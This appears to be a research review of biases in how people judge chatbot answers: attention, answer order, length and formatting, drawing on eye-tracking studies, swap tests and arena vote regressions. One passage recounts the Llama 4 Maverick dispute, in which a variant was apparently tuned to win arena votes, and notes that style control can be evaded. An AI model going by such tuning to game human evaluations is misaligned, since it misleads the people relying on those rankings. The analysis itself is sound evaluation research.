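People may read more of an answer because they already favour it. Suppose one answer about replacing a light switch begins by telling the user to leave the power on. The rater stops there and reads the other, safer answer twice. The tracking data will show far more attention to the safer answer, but the rater's judgement caused the extra attention.

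The timing of people's looks suggests that much of the link runs this way. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between pairs of AI-generated images in 1,800 trials. Choices took 11 seconds on average. People looked about equally at both images until roughly one second before they pressed a key, then turned towards the one they would choose, and were looking at it about 80 per cent of the time when they made the choice. The last image they looked at predicted their choice with 76 per cent accuracy, but the first did not predict it. The shift could mean that people were still forming a preference, or that they were looking at an image they had already picked.

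Psychologists have argued over this late shift for years. *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments* describes one theory, a loop in which people look at what they like and come to like what they look at. *The Tell-Tale Look* sets out a rival view, in which gaze reflects what people plan to choose, whether or not they like it. In *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value*, Isham and Geng (2013) asked people which of two objects was more pleasing or looked more organic, and had them rate each object's beauty separately. Gaze predicted their choices better than it predicted their ratings. This counts against treating the time a rater spends on an answer as a measure of how good the rater thinks it is.

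To find out whether attention can change a choice, researchers have to manipulate attention. In *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time*, participants preferred the longer-shown face 57 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval, about 55 to 59). Exposure time made no difference when another group judged which face was rounder. A review, *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, reports that people were 6 to 11 per cent more likely to choose food or art items when they saw them for 900 milliseconds instead of 300.

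In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) found a smaller effect with gambles. Participants chose between a certain number of points and a 50 per cent chance of a larger number. The researchers used an eye tracker to remove the options once a participant had looked at both, usually when the last look was on an option they had picked in advance. A message then told the participant to choose. When the last look tended to fall on the gamble, participants treated 100 certain points as equal to a 50 per cent chance of 266. When it tended to fall on the certain points, they treated 100 certain points as equal to a 50 per cent chance of 283. Participants had not looked at the favoured option for longer overall, so the effect seems to have come from what they saw last.

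Researchers can distort the results of experiments like these if they drop trials in which the eye tracker never triggers the message. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* criticises an earlier study of moral choices for dropping 16 per cent of its trials for this reason. In many of those trials, people had looked only at the option they already preferred. Le Pelley and Newell avoided this problem by keeping every trial.

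Attention can therefore cause a preference, at least a slight one, when people judge faces, snacks or gambles within a few seconds. Chatbot answers are different because raters learn more as they read, and may find a useful step in a good answer or an error in a bad one. None of the three studies of chatbot answers controlled how much raters read, so the studies cannot show how much attention affected raters' choices. An experiment could hide the second half of one answer from randomly selected raters, but this would change what they know as well as how long they look.

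The recording methods also affect how people read. Blurred text requires a small hand movement to read each word, which may lead people to skip more than usual. It also prevents them from glancing ahead at a heading or list. In PreferRead's pilot study, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking, and seven of them complained that it slowed them down. Webcams leave the text readable but locate the eyes poorly, and de Langis and colleagues rejected them as unsuitable for the small eye movements of reading. The finding that workers looked at slightly different words on the left and right is therefore less secure than the finding that they concentrated on the early part of an answer. PreferRead also supports the second finding, using a method with different faults.

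### What unread endings imply for long answers

No study has yet shown what these raters would have chosen if they had read every answer to the end, so the effect of unread endings on judgements of length can only be inferred. A rater who skips the last 50 words of a 300-word answer could miss a serious mistake, which would help the answer, or a warning to turn off the circuit breaker, which would hurt it. A chatbot that puts the warning first would win votes that an equally complete answer might lose by putting it last.

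Raters may also fail to penalise padding at the end of an answer, even when the instructions tell them to penalise unnecessary words, because they may not read that far. The padding still makes the answer take up more of the screen, and a rater may take its size as a sign of thoroughness. A verbosity bias could therefore arise without the rater reading the extra words. However, a rater in a hurry might see a long block of text and prefer the shorter answer.

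PreferRead may understate how much of a long answer goes unread. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items in their source to avoid overburdening the raters, and no answer in their data exceeded 338 words. They suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers to encourage them to read to the end.

Where researchers put the extra words could matter for the same reason. Many raters may respond only to an answer's length if the filler comes at the end, but if it comes at the beginning, they have to read through it to reach the useful part and may judge the answer more harshly.

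## Experiments and records on the order of the two answers

People in the webcam study read the left and right answers differently, but this does not mean they chose one side more often. Swapping the two answers directly tests whether position affects the choice. Records of ordinary comparisons contain far more votes, but they only show how often the first answer won, and that also depends on which chatbots wrote the first answers.

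### Swap tests on human raters

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) built CoBBLEr, a set of tests for LLM judges, and tried some of the tests on people. For the test of order, they hired 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers to a single question, seeing each pair once in each order. The page showed a reference answer and instructions to open answer A before answer B. Workers had to pick one of the two answers. Three workers judged each of 375 pairs, which gave 1,125 swap tests.

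The workers picked the same position both times in 20 per cent of pairs. Koo and colleagues report only the worse of two figures, apparently the larger of the shares for "first both times" and "second both times", and do not say which position it refers to. Random choice would give 25 per cent for each position, so the workers repeated a position slightly less often than they would have by guessing.

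Koo and colleagues conclude that people show biases, though weaker ones than LLM judges do on average. The 20 per cent figure for order can't establish a bias on its own, because the size of any bias depends on the figure for the other position, which is unreported and could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent.

| One position both times (reported) | Other position both times (assumed) | Same answer both times | Position effect |
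|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 5 points |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 10 points |

If the two figures were equal, the workers had no position bias but guessed in about 80 per cent of pairs. That would be a lot for chatbots of very different strengths, but the workers earned $2.50 for 30 comparisons, about eight cents each, so they had little reason to take their time. If the unreported figure was instead zero, they decided a fifth of the pairs by position alone.

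The same method did detect the influence of claims about majority opinion. In a separate test, workers saw each pair of answers twice and were told that most people preferred one answer the first time and the other answer the second time. They followed the claim both times in 47 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. An equally strong preference for one position would probably have shown up in the test of order.

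Koo and colleagues also used the choices from the order test to count how often workers picked the shorter and the longer answer. They report only the larger share, 52 per cent, and don't say whether it was for the shorter or the longer answers. Every pair appeared in both orders, so position cannot explain this small imbalance. It could easily be due to chance, since there were only 375 different pairs.

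In a larger swap test, reported in *PARIKSHA*, researchers at Microsoft and the data company Karya repeated 10 per cent of their comparisons, about 1,970 in ten Indian languages, with the answers flipped. Three raters judged each comparison on a smartphone. They could declare a tie, and they had to explain each choice aloud. On average, over 90 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same after the flip. Even if all the changed verdicts had favoured the answer shown first, that answer would have won at most 55 per cent of the time.

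The real effect was probably smaller than that. Each chatbot supplied answer A as often as answer B, so a difference in strength between chatbots could not favour either option. Across all 21,690 comparisons, *PARIKSHA* reports no particular lean towards A or B, but it shows this in a chart without exact figures.

In CoBBLEr, the same person saw both orders. The main text of *PARIKSHA* does not say whether this was also the case there, but its other figures suggest that it was. The raters had a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.54, which implies that any two of them gave the same verdict in roughly 70 per cent of comparisons. At that rate, two separate groups of three raters would reach the same majority verdict only about 85 per cent of the time. If the same people did judge both orders, some may have recognised a pair and repeated their earlier verdict, which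 would hide a position bias.

Many of the pairs may also have been too easy to reveal a bias. GPT-4, which judged the same comparisons, was also over 90 per cent consistent. In CoBBLEr, where it could not declare a tie, GPT-4 picked the same position in both orders for 23 per cent of pairs. A rater who can call a close comparison a tie has less need to choose by position, and the raters in *PARIKSHA* used ties more often than GPT-4 did. When both answers contained made-up facts, the raters named a winner in only 53 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-4.

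Two long answers rarely fit side by side on a phone, so the raters probably saw one above the other. If so, the results are some evidence that people don't strongly favour the top or bottom answer.

### Uneven win rates without a swap

Two collections of paid raters' judgements show a clearer lean, but in opposite directions. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had the data firm Scale AI send each pair of answers to three to five people. They combined the most similar judgements into one verdict per pair. The second answer won in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. In the remaining 22 per cent, the raters' choices roughly cancelled out.

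Among the 7,118 pairs with a winner, the second answer therefore won 41.6 / (41.6 + 36.5), or 53.3 per cent. The margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations, both suggested by Wang and colleagues, are a bias towards the answer read last (a recency bias) or stronger chatbots in the second position.

The strength of the preferences gives some indication of which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues note that the imbalance was greatest when raters thought one answer was only slightly better. Subtracting these cases from the totals gives the figures for stronger preferences.

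| Strength of preference | First answer won | Second answer won | Second answer's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 55.6% |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 51.6% |

A position bias should matter most when the answers are close, since raters have little else to base their choice on. If stronger chatbots had written more of the second answers, the imbalance should have been at least as great among strong preferences as among weak ones. The figures therefore fit a recency bias better, but they do not prove one. Many of the second answers could have come from chatbots that were only slightly better, which would mostly produce narrow wins.

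The raters had also marked each answer for helpfulness before choosing between the two. The second answer received the higher mark in 39.3 per cent of pairs and the first in 33.9 per cent. These marks do not confirm that the second answers were better, because the same raters gave them with both answers in front of them. If reading an answer last made it more impressive, that could have raised its mark as well as the preference for it.

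Combining several people's choices can also exaggerate a small lean. If three raters vote independently and each has a 52.2 per cent chance of choosing the second answer, that answer will win 53.3 per cent of the majority votes. Real raters respond to the same strengths and weaknesses, so their votes aren't independent and the exaggeration is probably smaller. Still, an individual rater's lean may have been less than 3.3 points.

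Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *PRIMEAPE* a larger imbalance in favour of the first answer. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had a team of 15 annotators compare them for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. With ties excluded, the first answer (A) won 58 to 64 per cent of judgements on every criterion except safety, where the direction varied by language.

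In describing the annotation process, they do not explain how they decided which answer became A, so the lean towards A could easily come from differences between the chatbots. Each question had answers from five chatbots, which made ten pairs. If the strongest chatbot always supplied answer A and won 80 per cent of the time in its four pairs, and the other six pairs split evenly, answer A would win 62 per cent of the time overall without any position bias.

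The way the annotators worked also makes a large position bias less likely. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts where necessary and wrote two or three sentences to justify each preference. One annotator judged each pair and someone else reviewed the judgement. An annotator could still favour the first answer and find reasons for it afterwards, but the task gave them more opportunity to notice when the second was better.

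### The even split in the French arena

The most precise record comes from Compar:IA, where Zilinskas and colleagues found that answer A won 49.94 per cent of 137,293 votes (p = 0.67). If voters favoured neither position, chance would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three. Answer A's share was between 49.6 and 50.7 per cent in each of the arena's four modes, and these departures from an even split are all small enough to be due to chance.

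The even win rates would rule out all but a tiny average bias if "answer A" always appeared on the same side of the screen. But Zilinskas and colleagues say the rates are consistent with the "balanced construction" of the data release, without explaining how its compilers balanced it. If the website placed the chatbots at random and the release preserved their positions, the even split is good evidence that voters did not favour a side.

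If the compilers shuffled the labels A and B later, we can't use the even split to judge whether position affected the votes. Suppose visitors chose the left answer 55 per cent of the time. After a random shuffle, half of the left-hand answers would be labelled A. Answer A would win 55 per cent of the votes when it had been on the left and 45 per cent when it had been on the right, or 50 per cent overall. Selecting votes so that A and B had the same number of wins would also conceal the bias.

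In the custom mode, visitors picked the two chatbots themselves, and answer A won 50.1 per cent of their votes. If visitors had usually named their favourite first and the website had shown it first, answer A would probably have won more often. The even result could mean that the website or the compilers shuffled the order, or that visitors named the chatbots in no particular order.

Zilinskas and colleagues also left out ties, which is sensible for ranking chatbots but removes many of the comparisons that voters found closest. Voters with no clear preference could declare a tie instead of choosing a side, as in *PARIKSHA*.

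### The same test on LLM judges

LLM judges can show a position bias even when they choose the same position in both orders less often than the workers in CoBBLEr did. Mikhailov and colleagues had twelve LLM judges compare the *PRIMEAPE* answers in both orders. On average, the judges chose the first answer both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons and the second answer both times in 4.2 per cent. Choosing at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would give 11 per cent for each position, so the judges favoured the answer shown first.

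The judges gave the same verdict in both orders 64.8 per cent of the time. In about 16 per cent of comparisons, they named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, the answer shown first won 57 per cent of the time overall. This lean is larger than the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the second answer was favoured 53.3 per cent of the time, although the judges here faced different questions and could declare ties.

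The models differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose the first answer both times in 45.7 per cent of comparisons and the second in only 3.5 per cent. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the figures were 2.2 and 1.1 per cent. GPT-5 favoured the second answer, choosing it both times in 6.1 per cent of comparisons and the first in 1.0 per cent. All twelve judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the average may not describe newer models.

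These results also suggest a way to check whether the annotators' preference for answer A comes from position bias. Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders largely removes its own position bias. If the judges still preferred the answers labelled A by a wide margin, those answers were probably better, and the annotators may have noticed this. If the judges split evenly, a human position bias would be more plausible, though the judges might use different criteria from the annotators.

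### How large a human position effect could be

When raters must read with some care or explain their choices, an average position effect of more than about three percentage points seems unlikely across a mix of easy and close pairs. The flipped comparisons in *PARIKSHA* limit the effect to at most five points, and its raters chose the two options evenly, which suggests a smaller effect. PreferRead, the mouse-tracking study, also found no preference for either position, with a margin of error of about two points. Both studies could have missed a smaller average effect.

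The effect could be larger among close pairs. If position affected raters only in the closest quarter of pairs, an average effect of two points across all pairs would mean that the favoured position won 58 per cent of the close ones. Among the slight preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 55.6 per cent, which would fit such an effect only if the chatbots in the two positions were equally good.

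Close pairs are likely to become more common as the chatbots being compared become more alike. Forced choices, low pay and large batches may also make raters more likely to choose by position. The workers in CoBBLEr faced a forced choice and low pay, and their results are equally consistent with a position effect of up to ten points and with no effect.

Ranking more than two answers at once could introduce a different kind of position effect. In another part of their study, Koo and colleagues had six workers rank 13 answers to each question by dragging them into order. A worker may leave an answer near the top because it started there and moving it takes effort. Koo and colleagues tested people for order bias only with pairs of answers, so their results don't show whether this happened.

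Even a noticeable position bias does not favour any particular chatbot if a website randomises the order for every comparison, because each chatbot then appears in the favoured position about half the time. The bias still makes the votes noisier and pulls win rates slightly towards 50 per cent. If one chatbot always appeared in the favoured position, however, and the bias led it to win 53 per cent of otherwise even comparisons, its Bradley-Terry score would rise by 0.12 relative to its opponent's.

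Only a large study could settle whether order affects people's choices between answers of similar quality. If people chose the answer in one position 52 per cent of the time, detecting that preference would take about 4,900 independent votes on such close pairs alone, whereas Koo and colleagues collected 2,250 judgements on pairs of all kinds. The study should also show each order to different raters and require them to pick one answer, to show what people do when they cannot decide.

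## Experiments that vary the length of an answer

Researchers can test the effect of length more directly by having people judge a shorter and a longer version of the same answer. This removes differences between chatbots, but the extra words may still add useful information, and preferring the longer version for that reason is not a verbosity bias. The extra words can also make an answer sound more confident or more technical.

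### Longer explanations for the same answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people trust a chatbot's answer more when it comes with a longer explanation. They had language models answer multiple-choice exam questions and trivia questions, then explain each answer at three lengths. Participants read a question with one of the explanations and estimated the probability that the answer was right. All three explanations accompanied the same answer, so its chance of being right did not depend on their length.

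Of the 301 people in the study, 179 took part in the experiment on length, and each judged 40 questions. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of the model's certainty. The researchers separately varied the stated certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure".

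Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when there was no explanation. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, so the results were 25 times more probable if length made a difference than if it made none. The Bayes factor does not measure the size of the effect.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, and the Bayes factor was about four to one in favour of no difference.

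Steyvers and colleagues call this a length bias and suggest that participants read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. But the longer versions also gave reasons for the answer. One question asks what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and the model correctly answers that it is their velocity. The long explanation that opens with doubt goes on to explain that the carts must be moving together, while the short one gives a wrong reason for doubt and then names a different option as correct. People who read the long version therefore had a good reason, apart from its length, to trust the answer more.

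Across all the questions, though, both right and wrong answers came with reasons, and most participants could not tell good reasons from bad ones. When participants answered the exam questions with GPT-3.5's help, they got 51 per cent right, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-3.5 alone. A specialist might have used the extra reasoning to catch mistakes.

The answers were the same at all three lengths, so if participants had judged the model's accuracy correctly, their average confidence would have been the same too. At least one version must therefore have misled them. The long one could have made them too confident, which would fit a bias towards length, but the bare nine-word answer could also have made them too doubtful. The experiment also measured trust in one answer at a time. People probably tend to choose the answer they trust more, but the participants never chose between a long version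 and a short one.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm and how contextualised a chatbot's answers were for about 400 participants. Contextualising the answers made them 21 words longer, but length did not predict how persuasive they were. The standardised coefficient for length was 0.064, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.08 to 0.21, so a small effect is possible. Because the answers became longer and more contextualised at the same time, the analysis cannot separate the effects of the two.

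### Padded versions of the same text

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) was a cleaner test of padding, though it used peer reviews of scientific papers instead of chatbot answers. Researchers wrote a longer version of each of ten reviews without adding content. In a randomised trial, people involved in a conference then scored the quality of the reviews. Steyvers and colleagues, who cite the trial in support of their own result, report that these people found the longer versions more persuasive and informative. If the extra words added nothing, this is a verbosity bias in the strict sense.

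The closest equivalent for chatbot answers had the opposite result. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. They told it to lengthen each answer and then to shorten the lengthened version, changing nothing else either time. Raters compared only the two rewritten versions. Rewriting can leave traces, such as smoother phrasing, and this procedure makes it likely that both versions have them.

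The researchers recruited 300 paid raters in the United States and the United Kingdom and collected three judgements on each pair, so most raters judged only one pair. Raters could declare a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. The researchers also made similar pairs for other features, including jargon, and scored all the pairs with four reward models. The table shows how often the altered version won.

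| Change to the answer | Preferred by people | Preferred by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The human figure for length means that at least two of the three raters preferred the longer answer in 30 of 89 pairs, excluding pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 24 to 44 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the preference for shorter answers. Individual raters were more divided. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that only 14 of the 89 verdicts were unanimous. In the other 75, one rater chose the other answer or a tie. If all of these dissenters chose the other answer, the longer version received about 43 per cent of individual votes, which is a much milder preference for the shorter one.

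The longer versions may have added more than padding. In the paper's example, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. The new version mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training". Raters in the jargon experiment disliked technical language even more than raters in the length experiment disliked extra words, so wording like this could explain part of the preference for the shorter versions.

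Padding may have helped the peer reviews and hurt the chatbot answers because of how people saw the texts. Evaluators in the peer-review trial scored reviews instead of choosing between a review and its padded copy. Raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues saw both versions together, so they could easily see that the longer one made the same points in more words. In an ordinary pairwise comparison, the two answers come from different chatbots and make different points, which makes redundancy harder to spot. Raters who reject padding when they see it beside the original might still reward it in an arena.

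A scalar reward model scores each version separately, which could be one reason the reward models favoured length more than people did. It can't be the whole reason, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges that were given both versions together, and the judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

LLM judges respond differently to padding. On a scale where zero means no preference for length, three of five judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44 on the 50 padded pairs that Soumik built. Claude scored −0.12, so it tended to penalise the filler. It also chose the complete answer over a cut-off version 96 per cent of the time, so it was not simply favouring short answers.

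### Short answers against wrong ones

In an early study, *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji tested whether raters would accept factual errors if an answer was longer. They had GPT-4 write 12 types of answer to 40 general questions and edited the answers by hand where necessary. Half of the types were about 100 words long and half about 50. Some were correct and well written, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others contained spelling or grammatical mistakes.

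On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of them. GPT-4 and Claude-1 were the LLM judges. Each pair appeared in both orders, so position bias should not explain a preference for long answers. Wu and Aji describe the crowd's position bias inconsistently, calling the crowd almost unbiased in one place and reporting a notable preference for the first answer in another. The experts leaned towards the second answer.

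Wu and Aji converted the judgements into Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns differences in rating into expected win rates, much like the Bradley-Terry model. Each type of answer started at 1,000 points. An answer rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
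| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 50 words | 921 | 855 | 582 | 662 |

The crowd rated all six types of long answer above all six types of short answer. Its ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would beat a short, correct one 58 per cent of the time, while the experts' ratings imply about 31 per cent. Some of these errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The experts did rate long answers with grammatical mistakes above short, correct ones, whereas both LLM judges rated them lower.

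Wu and Aji conclude that all the judges were biased towards longer texts and that the experts were the least biased. They based the comparison on how often each group chose the longer answer. In the Elo ratings, however, the extra 50 words raised an answer's score by more among the experts (154 points, averaged over the six types) than among the crowd (93 points). The crowd's ratings may be closer together because its votes were more random. The experts' ratings are imprecise because some types of answer appeared in only 28 of their comparisons.

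A preference for the longer correct answer does not prove verbosity bias, because GPT-4 had to leave out information to keep an answer to 50 words. Wu and Aji note that the scoring criteria included the level of detail; a rater who followed them should often have picked the longer answer.

A second round, in which raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, gives better evidence of a bias. The correct answers contained no factual errors at either length, so their accuracy ratings should have been about equal. For accuracy, the crowd rated the long ones 93 points higher and the experts rated them 140 points higher, equivalent to win rates of 63 and 69 per cent. GPT-4 rated them only 42 points higher, equivalent to a win rate of 56 per cent. Either raters let the extra detail influence their judgement of accuracy, or they counted completeness as part of accuracy.

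### Changes in tone that come with length

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that ratings of one quality can affect ratings of another. They showed raters some answers that a chatbot had written to a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as containing more factual errors, although being irrelevant did not make them less true. A good first impression, such as the impression that a long answer is thorough, might raise ratings for accuracy in the same way.

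In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues used instructions hidden from raters to make chatbots write more assertively or cautiously, and in simpler or more complex language. One group of raters scored the answers' quality from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Assertive and complex answers scored slightly higher for quality, and cautious ones scored lowest. Raters missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive.

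The instruction to write cautiously also tended to make answers shorter. These answers made fewer factual claims and so contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but the raters marked more errors in them. The cautious tone probably caused this distrust, though someone who looked only at length might conclude that people distrust short answers.

Raters also wrongly saw assertive and complex answers as less repetitive. They may therefore penalise a chatbot less for repeating itself confidently than for doing so hesitantly. Raters could also mark a longer answer down for its tone. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise "improves cardiovascular health", while the long one says only that people "may experience" an improvement. Steyvers and colleagues guarded against this problem by varying stated certainty separately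 from length.

Hosking and colleagues also plotted quality scores against the length of each answer. Scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves, then fell. Raters marked more factual errors in very short and very long answers than in those in between. The researchers did not control how long the answers were, so this was not an experiment on length. The answers were also of three kinds (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), and the best length may have differed between them. A better chatbot could also have written answers that were both longer and more useful.

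### When people prefer the shorter answer

Short answers do best when the user needs very little information. In *Keep it Short*, Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022) had 72 people each make eight requests to a voice assistant and compared short replies with its usual responses. Participants found the short replies about as useful and likable, more efficient, especially after commands, and in some cases easier to understand. Someone who asks for the lights to be turned off can see the result, so a full sentence confirming it adds little. Listeners also can't skim a spoken reply the way readers can skim a written one.

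Brevity may lose its advantage when a short reply is ambiguous. In *Understanding User Preferences of Voice Assistant Answer Structures for Personal Health Data* (2024), a voice assistant answered questions about personal health data in several formats. Full sentences took the longest to hear, but participants considered them just as efficient and less ambiguous. Although participants wanted the assistant to be technical and efficient rather than sociable, they did not favour the shortest reply.

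Smaller studies suggest that people also differ in how much they want to hear or read. In *LLM-Mediated Domain-Specific Voice Agents* (2024), two participants were annoyed by one voice assistant's long-winded answers, while a third participant found another assistant too brief. Participants in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) compared chatbots that used more or fewer exchanges to answer a question, which is different from giving longer or shorter answers. One participant wanted fewer exchanges for simple questions but a more conversational style for unfamiliar or complicated ones.

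People may say they value longer answers even when they don't read them in full. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people discussed health questions with chatbots. They were more likely to report scanning the longer answers for relevant information than reading them in full, but when the researchers asked about length, they tended to say that they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. They may have liked being able to look up what they needed, or assumed that the parts they skipped were useful.

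Raters who prefer the shorter answer can also be making a sensible guess about which answer is more accurate. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that verbose answers are often less accurate and that chatbots tend to write more when they are uncertain. A rater who cannot check the facts might therefore do better to distrust a long answer, although some questions need one.

The original length of an answer may explain some of the disagreement among the experiments. Steyvers and colleagues compared explanations of about nine words with ones of up to about 115, and Wu and Aji compared answers of 50 and 100 words. At these lengths, a few more sentences can add a reason or an example that the reader wants. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with GPT-4o's ordinary answers, which were probably already complete, so lengthening them mostly added repetition and fussier wording. A preference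 that rises with length and then falls, like the one in Hosking and colleagues' plot, would fit all three results. The length at which it starts to fall would depend on how much detail the question requires.

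## Length in large collections of human votes

Experiments on padding use at most a few hundred answers, which researchers have written or altered. Arenas can collect many thousands of votes on chatbots' ordinary answers to visitors' own questions. No one controls the length of those answers, so analysts have to work out afterwards how much of a longer answer's success comes from its length.

### Chatbot Arena's estimates from 2024

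In August 2024, LMSYS fitted three versions of its regression to Chatbot Arena's votes. One included only length, another only three kinds of formatting, and the third all four features. The table shows the coefficients, each for a difference of one standard deviation.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
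| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

When the regression includes length, lists, headers and bold text, length has by far the largest coefficient. Between two evenly matched chatbots, one standard deviation of extra length gives a 56 per cent chance of winning, while the same lead in lists, headers and bold text together gives 52 per cent. That formatting lead appears to give 55 per cent when length is left out of the regression. Adding formatting to the regression reduces the effect of length much less, lowering its coefficient from 0.267 to 0.249.

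The correction moved some chatbots a long way in the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini, which were among several chatbots tied for sixth, fell to 11th and 18th respectively. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth. But the size of these moves depends on which features the regression includes. Controlling for length alone lifted Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone lifted it to eighth. Its answers probably differed from its rivals' more in formatting than in length, so it gained less when the regression included both and attributed to length part of the effect that had seemed to come from formatting.

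These coefficients describe chatbots that companies have long since replaced, although Huang and colleagues still used them for comparison in October 2026. They also note that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. The scores shown by default therefore already include a correction for length.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned a tenth of its conversations with a single chatbot into comparisons between two since March 2026, and it began counting votes from those comparisons in May. These votes tend to involve longer questions and harder tasks, so the length of an answer may affect votes differently than it did in 2024.

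Arena also found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and it added a regression term to correct for this. The entry does not include the size of the bias. These visitors had not set out to compare two answers, and Arena counts only the votes that pick a winner, so position may have decided more of the close votes than it does in ordinary arena voting. If the longer answer appears on the left about half the time, this bias should not distort the estimated effect of length.

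### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

A high rank in an arena is good publicity, so companies have a reason to find out what wins votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the arena listed a variant called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model "to optimize for human preference".

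The operators traced the problem to their policy for companies that submit models, which they said Meta had not interpreted as they expected. They released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for the public to inspect and promised to update the policy. They also added the version of Maverick available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so that visitors could vote on it too.

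According to the operators, an early analysis suggested that the style and tone of the variant's answers were important to its success. The dispute shows that a developer may tune a model for an arena's voters, and length is one of the easiest features to change. But style includes formatting as well as length, so we can't tell from this case how much length itself mattered.

Style control only partly protects against this. It estimates a single length effect for all chatbots, so it would undercorrect for a model whose extra words won more votes than usual. A developer could also use features that the regression leaves out. Chen and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to style control because recent chatbots seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones.

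### Overlapping features in the French votes

The French government's arena, Compar:IA, opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed a release of its data from July 2026. Their main regression used 127,092 votes on 116 chatbots and included 13 features of the answers: length, five kinds of formatting, and seven measures of vocabulary, readability and sentence structure.

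They tried to measure only what each visitor had seen before voting. They left out answers given after the vote, which occurred in 11 per cent of the conversations, and removed any hidden reasoning before counting formatting. For length, however, they used token counts stored with the data. If some of those counts include hidden reasoning, they overstate how long the answers looked to visitors, which would make the effect of length harder to measure.

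The table shows how much the odds of winning change with a difference of one standard deviation in each kind of formatting. All the estimates control for which chatbots wrote the answers.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
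| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

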